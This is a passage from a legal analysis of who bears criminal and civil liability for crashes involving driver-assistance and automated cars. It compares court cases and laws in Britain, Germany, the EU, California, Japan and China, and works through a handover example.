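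There was a lot of such evidence in McGee's case. Tesla had written a message for drivers who hold the accelerator down for more than six seconds, so it had foreseen that some would. It also had a record of his 23 strikeouts. Tesla replies that Florida law does not make manufacturers insure the world against reckless drivers, and that punishing companies for adding safety features will discourage them from adding more. That worry is reasonable where a claimant demands a feature that nobody had yet built, but much weaker where a company's own car keeps recording the same misuse, because a longer lockout would not have taken protection away from attentive drivers.

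A designer who foresees an override may still not know how to respond, since a driver at speed may need full power to escape danger. Limiting power is easier to justify on a 30 mph street that ends at a house, provided the car can reliably determine its location. It will not be clear whether such a limit would have saved Avila until investigators establish how long Butler pressed the pedal and what the car had detected.

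### Drivers in court outside the United States

Courts elsewhere have mostly dealt with the driver alone. In England, Bhavesh Patel moved to the passenger seat of his Tesla on the M1 motorway while Autopilot was on. He pleaded guilty to dangerous driving in 2018, and the court banned him from driving for 18 months. In the Netherlands, a man fined for holding a phone in a Tesla argued that he was not the driver because Autopilot was steering, but the court rejected this argument.

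A Japanese case is closer to the lane change behind the lorry, because the victim was a motorcyclist. In April 2018, a Tesla Model X was following another vehicle on an expressway near Tokyo with Autopilot on and its driver dozing. When the vehicle ahead changed lanes, the Tesla accelerated into a group of people who had stopped after an earlier accident, killing Yoshihiro Umeda. The driver blamed the car, but in 2020 the Yokohama District Court convicted him of negligent driving causing death and gave him a suspended prison sentence. Because he had kept driving after he felt sleepy, the court did not need to decide whether an alert driver could have reacted in time.

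Umeda's family also sued Tesla in California, where a judge dismissed the case because Japan was the more suitable place to hear it. The Japanese court had ruled only on the driver, so neither court divided fault between the driver and Tesla.

China's highest court, the Supreme People's Court, has stated most directly that a driver who activates an assistance system is still the person performing the driving task. In February 2026 it published a "guiding case" about a drunk man in Zhejiang province who had switched on driver assistance and moved to the passenger seat. He had fitted a device that made the car behave as if his hands were on the wheel. The trial court convicted him of dangerous driving and sentenced him to a short detention and a fine.

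That result is sound for a driver who deliberately defeats the monitoring, since he removes the protection himself and knows its purpose. It is little guide to the case of a sober driver who watches the road and has half a second to react. None of these four criminal and traffic cases required the court to examine the maker's design, so they do not show that judges outside the United States think makers are blameless.

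### Which outcomes bind later courts

Chinese courts are supposed to refer to guiding cases when they decide similar ones, so the Zhejiang conviction carries more weight than an ordinary judgment. Most of the other outcomes carry little weight. The pleas by Vasquez, Riad and Patel determined only their own guilt. Uber's and McGee's settlements established nothing about fault, and neither did Tesla's 2024 settlement with the family of Walter Huang, who died when his Model X hit a motorway barrier in California with Autopilot on.

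One jury's verdict does not bind the next. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that the first American trial over a fatal Autopilot crash ended in Tesla's favour. That jury, in California in 2023, decided whether a different car had a manufacturing defect. The later verdict for Benavides's family concerned the system's design and the warnings to drivers, so the two verdicts don't contradict each other.

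Bloom's rulings may persuade other judges but do not bind them. *Banner* binds Florida's trial courts unless another of the state's appeal courts disagrees. A published decision from the Eleventh Circuit would bind the federal trial courts in its three states, but Florida's Supreme Court would still make the final decision on what counts as a defective product in Florida. Carmakers can also prevent such decisions by settling. According to Fortune, suits against Tesla over crashes have often ended in settlement or dismissal, so judges get few chances to decide how much a maker may rely on a driver to stop its car.

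## Laws that move liability from the human to the company

Courts have issued so few rulings that they could take decades to work out when a company should answer for a crash instead of the human. Some legislators have decided this in advance. Depending on the law, they move the punishment, the duty to pay for the harm or the burden of proof to the company.

Much of this new law would not help the woman behind the lorry. Britain and Germany relieve people of driving duties only in cars with an automated driving system, and hers has a driver assistance system. According to a Bundestag paper on Germany's 2017 reform, turning away from the road with only driver assistance switched on can still count as negligence.

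### Britain's immunity for the person in the driving seat

Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a car passes the self-driving test if it can travel safely and legally while nobody controls it or watches the road ready to step in immediately. The transport secretary can then authorise the car, provided that a company, probably the carmaker or the software developer, serves as its "authorised self-driving entity". The company must have a good reputation, enough money and the necessary competence, and it has general responsibility for making sure that the car keeps passing the test.

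While an authorised car drives itself, the person at the controls is a "user-in-charge". He still counts as the driver for most legal purposes, but he does not commit an offence through the way the car drives, for example if it runs a red light. His immunity changes when the car issues a takeover request, which starts a "transition period".

| Moment | His immunity for the way the car drives |
| --- | --- |
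| The car is driving itself and has made no request | Full |
| The car has made a request and the period is running | Full, and the car must keep driving safely and legally |
| The period has ended and he has not taken control | None, unless the offence results from the car's failure to deal safely with his lack of response |
| He has taken control | Only for the results of what the car did earlier, and only if he then drove as a careful and competent driver would |

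Under the rule in the last row, a driver who takes over from the car is not guilty of an offence that no careful driver could have avoided. This would protect him if, for example, the car had already pulled out in front of a motorcycle when he took the wheel.

The human's immunity covers only the driving. According to the Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025), the human must be awake, sober, licensed and in the driving seat. They may use the car's built-in screen, which switches off when the car requests a takeover, but not a mobile phone. They remain answerable for unpaid tolls, and for the driving itself if they have tampered with the car so that it drives itself where it is not authorised to.

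Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a defendant who claims immunity must prove that they were the user-in-charge and that the transition period had not run out. But if they claim that the car failed to cope safely when they didn't respond, they only need enough evidence to raise the issue, and the prosecution must then disprove the claim beyond reasonable doubt. This is fair, because the defendant cannot prove what the software did.

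If an authorised car commits a traffic infraction, the transport secretary can order the company to prevent a repeat, compensate people or pay a penalty, and can suspend or withdraw the authorisation. The human's offence does not pass to the company, so nobody is convicted of careless driving for how the car drove. The crimes in the Act concern information. Misleading the regulator about safety can lead to five years in prison, or fourteen if the hidden danger then kills or seriously injures someone.

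The government can also require the company to nominate an individual, with that person's consent, to be responsible for the information the company gives it. If the company commits an information offence, the nominated person commits it too, unless they took all reasonable precautions. This is close to Kiener's idea of taking on answerability in advance, except that the nominated person answers for the information and not for the crash.

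A car that needs nobody at the controls has no user-in-charge. A licensed operator must then detect and deal with problems on the journey. One company can be both the operator and the self-driving entity, as a robotaxi firm might well be.

### An insurer that pays before anyone has proved fault

The *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018* requires the insurer to compensate anyone injured in an accident that an insured car causes, or partly causes, while driving itself. The injured person need not show that anybody was careless or that the car was defective. If she contributed to the accident, the insurer can reduce the payment as it could in an ordinary claim.

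The person who would otherwise have been driving can also claim, which ordinary compulsory insurance does not allow. He gets nothing if the accident was wholly due to his own negligence in letting the car start driving itself when that was not appropriate. The policy can also exclude his claim if he skipped an update he should have known was safety-critical. In that case the insurer must still pay an injured cyclist, but it can recover the money from him.

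Once the insurer has settled with the victim, it can claim from anyone else who was liable to her, such as another driver or the carmaker. The arrangement works because the injured person doesn't have to wait while two companies argue about software. Who bears the cost in the end still depends on older law, under which the insurer has to prove negligence or a product defect.

The insurance rules have been in force since April 2021, but they apply only to vehicles that the government has listed as able to drive themselves. That list was empty when it was first published in 2022. The immunity is not yet in force. CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* gives the second half of 2027 for full implementation. Ministers cannot authorise any car until Parliament has approved a statement of safety principles, and the government published a draft for consultation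 only in June 2026.

Driverless passenger services can start earlier under a separate permit scheme. In London the government needs Transport for London's consent to issue these permits, and no service had begun there by October, according to the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026).

### Germany keeps the keeper

German legislators changed less because victims could already claim from the car's keeper. The keeper, usually the owner, is liable for injuries the car causes even if he did nothing wrong. The only general exception is *force majeure*, an extraordinary outside event, and the Wissenschaftliche Dienste of the Bundestag explain that a fault in the car's automation does not normally count as one. An injured cyclist can claim directly from the keeper's insurer, whether a human, an assistance system or an automated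 system was steering.

The driver is also liable unless he rebuts the presumption that he was at fault. Germany's road traffic act, the *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (1909), requires him to stay alert enough while an automated system is driving to resume control "without delay" when it prompts him. Legislators doubled the cap on the keeper's liability for personal injury to €10 million where an automated system is driving, to reflect the added risk.

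This protects victims well but moves little liability to the company. If a software error causes harm, the keeper's insurer pays, and the keeper may lose his no-claims discount. The person in the driving seat is also worse off than in Britain. If the automated system injures him, strict liability does not cover him because he was operating the car, so he has to prove a claim against somebody else.

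For driverless cars, Germany added the role of "technical supervisor", a natural person who can switch off the driving function or approve a manoeuvre from outside the car. Suppose a broken-down van blocks the lane and the car can pass only by crossing a solid line. The car must stop, propose manoeuvres and send the supervisor enough data to judge them. It may continue only if she approves one. In the terms used for cars with drivers, this is a confirmed action and she is its requester. The car must still refuse any manoeuvre she specifies that would endanger people.

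The supervisor does not have to watch the car continuously. The law does not presume that she was at fault, so she is liable only if somebody proves that she neglected her duties. This is sensible because she sees only what the car sends her, and under a presumption of fault she would be blamed for events she did not know about. The keeper has to maintain the driving system and make sure that somebody performs the supervisor's tasks. In a robotaxi fleet the keeper is a company, so the basic rule, unchanged, makes a business strictly liable. The scheme has had little use so far, and in April 2026 no vehicle in Germany had an operating permit for level 4.

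### Easier proof against the maker

A German insurer that has paid a cyclist can try to recover the money from the carmaker. According to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste, such claims are often slow and often fail, because the insurer has limited access to the data and must prove a specific breach. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, should make proof easier.

The new directive counts software as a "product", which lawyers had long disputed under the 1985 directive. An injured person still has to show a defect and a link between the defect and the harm, but the new directive makes this easier. If her claim is plausible, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, and if the maker refuses, the court must presume a defect. The court must also presume a defect if the product obviously malfunctioned in normal use or broke a mandatory safety rule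 meant to prevent that kind of harm. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, she only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The maker can rebut each of these presumptions.

The directive also covers driver assistance, so the motorcyclist hit during the unrequested lane change could use it. He knows nothing about the software, but he can show that the car pulled out in front of him in clear weather. A court might well treat that as a sign of a likely defect, and the maker would then have to produce its test records or risk losing. The driver's slow reaction would not reduce what the maker owes him, because another person's contribution to the harm does not reduce the maker's liability to the victim. In the Benavides case in Florida, by contrast, Tesla's share of the compensation was cut to a third because the driver was also at fault.

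Makers also remain liable for defects that their own updates introduce, and for failing to supply updates needed for safety. They are generally not liable for a defect that nobody could have discovered with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Good testing alone does not establish this defence, because it may still miss a defect that was discoverable.

The new rules apply only to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to change their own laws. They have not yet applied to any crash. A car sold in November 2026 stays under the old rules even if it crashes in 2032, unless a software update has changed it so substantially that it counts as a new product.

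The European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022. It covered fault-based claims, including those against people and companies that use AI systems made by others. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a proven fault had caused the harm. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. The withdrawal matters little to someone suing a carmaker, who can use the product rules, but someone hurt because a robotaxi operator cleaned its sensors badly has to prove the operator's fault under national law.

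### California sends the notice to the maker

In September 2025, police in San Bruno, near San Francisco, stopped a Waymo car that had made an illegal U-turn but had no driver to ticket. California had already passed a law to address this problem, Assembly Bill 1777, which took effect in July 2026. An officer can now issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer, which must report it to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles.

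The notice carries no automatic fine, but it puts the violation on record with the DMV, which issues the company's permits and can restrict or suspend them. A limit on fleet size could hurt a robotaxi company far more than a traffic fine. But the company may face no consequence until the DMV decides to act, while a human driver who runs a red light gets a penalty whether or not a regulator sees a pattern.

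The notices also don't compensate anyone, so an injured person still has to bring an ordinary negligence or product liability claim. The manufacturer must have insurance, a bond or other proof that it can pay $5 million in damages.

Congress has not filled the gap. The House of Representatives passed a bill on automated cars, the SELF DRIVE Act, in 2017, but the Senate did not. A House subcommittee approved a new bill with the same name in February 2026. These bills mainly concern federal safety standards and how far states may set their own. Under existing federal law, a maker that complies with a vehicle safety standard can still be liable under state law, so a new national standard might not settle who pays after a crash.

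### What carmakers have promised

A maker could also accept liability voluntarily. In 2015 Volvo said that it would accept "full liability whenever one of its cars is in autonomous mode". That is a broad promise, but Volvo did not then sell the public a car that would have tested it.

In 2022 motoring magazines reported that Mercedes would take legal responsibility whenever Drive Pilot, its level 3 system, was driving. Mercedes's own explanations were narrower, saying it would stand behind the system if the driver had followed the instructions and the system had not worked as designed. Philip Koopman, an American specialist in automated car safety, has pointed out that product liability law largely requires this anyway. Under Mercedes's wording, a driver or his insurer might have to show that the system had failed before the company would pay, although the headlines could lead drivers to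 think it would pay after any crash.

In July 2025, the Chinese carmaker BYD promised to pay for losses caused by its automatic parking system in China, and told customers to contact the company instead of their insurer. The promise is useful to customers but costs BYD little, since most parking accidents happen at walking pace.

A carmaker's promise that depends on the car being "in autonomous mode" also leaves open who answers during a handover, when disputes are most likely. A cyclist has no contract with the carmaker, so she may be unable to enforce a promise it made in a press release.

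### Two seconds late

Suppose an automated car is driving itself along a main road while the man in the driving seat watches a film. It detects roadworks that it can't handle and gives him ten seconds to take over. He doesn't respond in that time, so it starts to pull over. One second later it hits a cyclist and breaks her leg. He takes the wheel one second after the crash, two seconds past the deadline. Assume that each place has approved the car and that Britain's 2024 Act is in force.

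| | Britain | Germany | California |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who pays the cyclist first | The car's insurer | The keeper's insurer | The man, the maker or their insurers, once she proves a claim or they settle |
| What she has to prove | The car caused the accident while driving itself | The car's operation caused her injury | The man was negligent or the car was defective |
| Can the man be punished? | Perhaps for careless driving, but not if the car's failure to stop safely caused the offence | Yes, for negligent injury, if his delay was careless and contributed | Perhaps with a traffic fine; a serious charge would need recklessness |
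| What can happen to the company? | Orders, a penalty or loss of authorisation | Regulatory fines or loss of approval | A notice, then restrictions on its permit |

In Britain, the man's immunity ended one second before the collision. But the car was supposed to deal safely with a person who didn't respond, and it hit a cyclist while pulling over. If he offers some evidence of this, the prosecution has to disprove it. He would probably escape conviction unless the car pulled over safely and something else caused the collision, such as the cyclist swerving into its path. The company could be taken to court over the crash itself only if it had misled the regulator about safety.

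His lateness might also affect the insurance claim. Under the 2018 Act, a car counts as driving itself only if nobody controls it and it does not need monitoring. A lawyer could argue that it did need monitoring once the ten seconds had passed. If a court agreed, the cyclist would have to prove that the man was negligent. The same insurer would probably still pay, because the policy has to cover both him and the automated system, but she would have a harder case.

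German law required the driver to respond "without delay", meaning without culpable delay, and set no fixed ten-second deadline. A court could find that even nine seconds was too slow if he noticed the request at once but wanted to see the end of a scene. It could also excuse twelve seconds if the warning was faint. The cyclist can claim compensation without waiting for a ruling on the driver's delay, because the vehicle's keeper is strictly liable. German courts cannot convict a company of a crime, so prosecutors would have to find an individual engineer or manager whose negligence contributed to the injury.

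In California, the man counts as the car's operator because he is in the driver's seat. The new notices are aimed at cars without drivers, so an officer who finds him at the wheel may well give him the ticket. If the cyclist sues him and the maker, a jury would divide the fault. Suppose it assigns him 60% and the maker 40%, and sets her medical bills and lost wages at $120,000 and her pain and suffering at $80,000. Each defendant is liable for all of the first sum but only for its own share of the second. If the man has no money, she can collect up to

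$120,000 + 0.4 × $80,000 = $152,000

from the maker. His insurance may cover little of the rest, since California requires a policy of only $30,000 for one person's injuries.

Suppose the car stops safely after ten seconds, but two seconds later the startled man grabs the wheel, accelerates and hits the cyclist. He is then driving, so he is likely to bear the blame in all three places. The cyclist still gets paid easily in Germany, but in Britain the insurer's special duty no longer applies unless she can show that the car partly caused the accident before he took over. A few seconds of data can therefore determine which law applies as well as who was careless.

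### Do these laws make cars too expensive or users too careless?

Companies object that the new duties are too burdensome. The German technology association Bitkom, in *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026), argues that requiring a full inspection of driverless cars every 90 days is disproportionate because the cars check themselves continuously and already undergo other inspections. Kleemann and Arzt (2021), in *Das Gesetz zum „autonomen" Fahren in Deutschland*, found that a private person could hardly meet the duties that Germany places on keepers of such cars.

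Bitkom has a fair point about the fixed interval, although a self-check can't find a fault that the software isn't designed to detect. A high cost doesn't justify leaving liability with the human, because somebody already pays for the cyclist's treatment and the carmaker is better placed than the person in the seat to prevent the next crash. If automated cars crash less, the total bill will shrink. *Automated vehicles* (2026), the British consultation on safety principles, cites a study of Waymo's robotaxis over 25.3 million miles that found 92% fewer claims for bodily injury than for human drivers. The study used Waymo's own data and American roads, so the result is encouraging but is weak evidence about private cars on British roads.

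Makers can avoid many of these duties by selling driver assistance instead. Mercedes and BMW both offered level 3 systems in Germany for about €6,000, but announced in early 2026 that they were dropping them from new versions of their flagship models and concentrating on level 2. BMW cited weak demand and the cost of sensors and computing, so there is no evidence that liability drove the decision. Whatever the reason, the move to level 2 leaves the human with the legal duty to supervise, even as the system becomes able to choose more manoeuvres. Britain's 2024 Act makes it an offence to market an unauthorised car as self-driving, which may prevent some misunderstandings but does not change that duty.

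An automated car is supposed to be safe while its user watches a film, so he does no harm by watching it. The worry that immunity makes users careless is therefore partly a misunderstanding. Carelessness does matter when he ignores a request, drives off drunk or skips an update, and the British laws keep him answerable for each of these. Full immunity for everything that happened after he pressed the button would be much harder to defend. But if he bore all the liability, the company would have less reason to make its warnings clear.

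### Whose clock and whose data?

Handovers are harder to regulate. The British Act requires a transition period long enough for the user to prepare and take control, but does not set a minimum in seconds. The Department for Transport has asked whether it should adopt a minimum like the ten seconds in UN Regulation 157, and notes that the new UN rules let the manufacturer justify its own figure. If one car allows six seconds and another fifteen, someone who hires different cars may not know how long they have to take control.

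Under the British law, a company cannot escape liability by having its software request a takeover half a second before a crash, because the user's immunity lasts until the takeover period ends. A deadline is still a crude way to divide responsibility, since a person can take the wheel before understanding the traffic. It would be fairer to base the minimum period on tests with people who respond slowly, and for prosecutors to consider what a careful person could have done after taking over.

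Every answer in the worked example depends on knowing when the car made its request, when the man touched the wheel and what the car was doing in between. The company usually holds the records that show this. Britain's Law Commissions, the official bodies that review the law, recommended keeping records for 39 months if they are needed for claims. That covers the three years an injured person has to sue, plus three months to retrieve the data. The UN guidelines set no period. By late 2025 the British government was considering the 39-month rule and a duty to share data with insurers, but had imposed neither.

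Makers reply that the records may reveal trade secrets and where people have been. These concerns justify limiting what they hand over, but not refusing to share the few time stamps that decide a claim, which take up almost no storage. Germany already requires keepers of driverless cars to give an injured person the data she needs for a claim. The EU directive goes further, since a company that withholds the evidence can lose the case. But the directive cannot supply data that the car never recorded, so regulators need to decide what cars must store before allowing the cars on the road.
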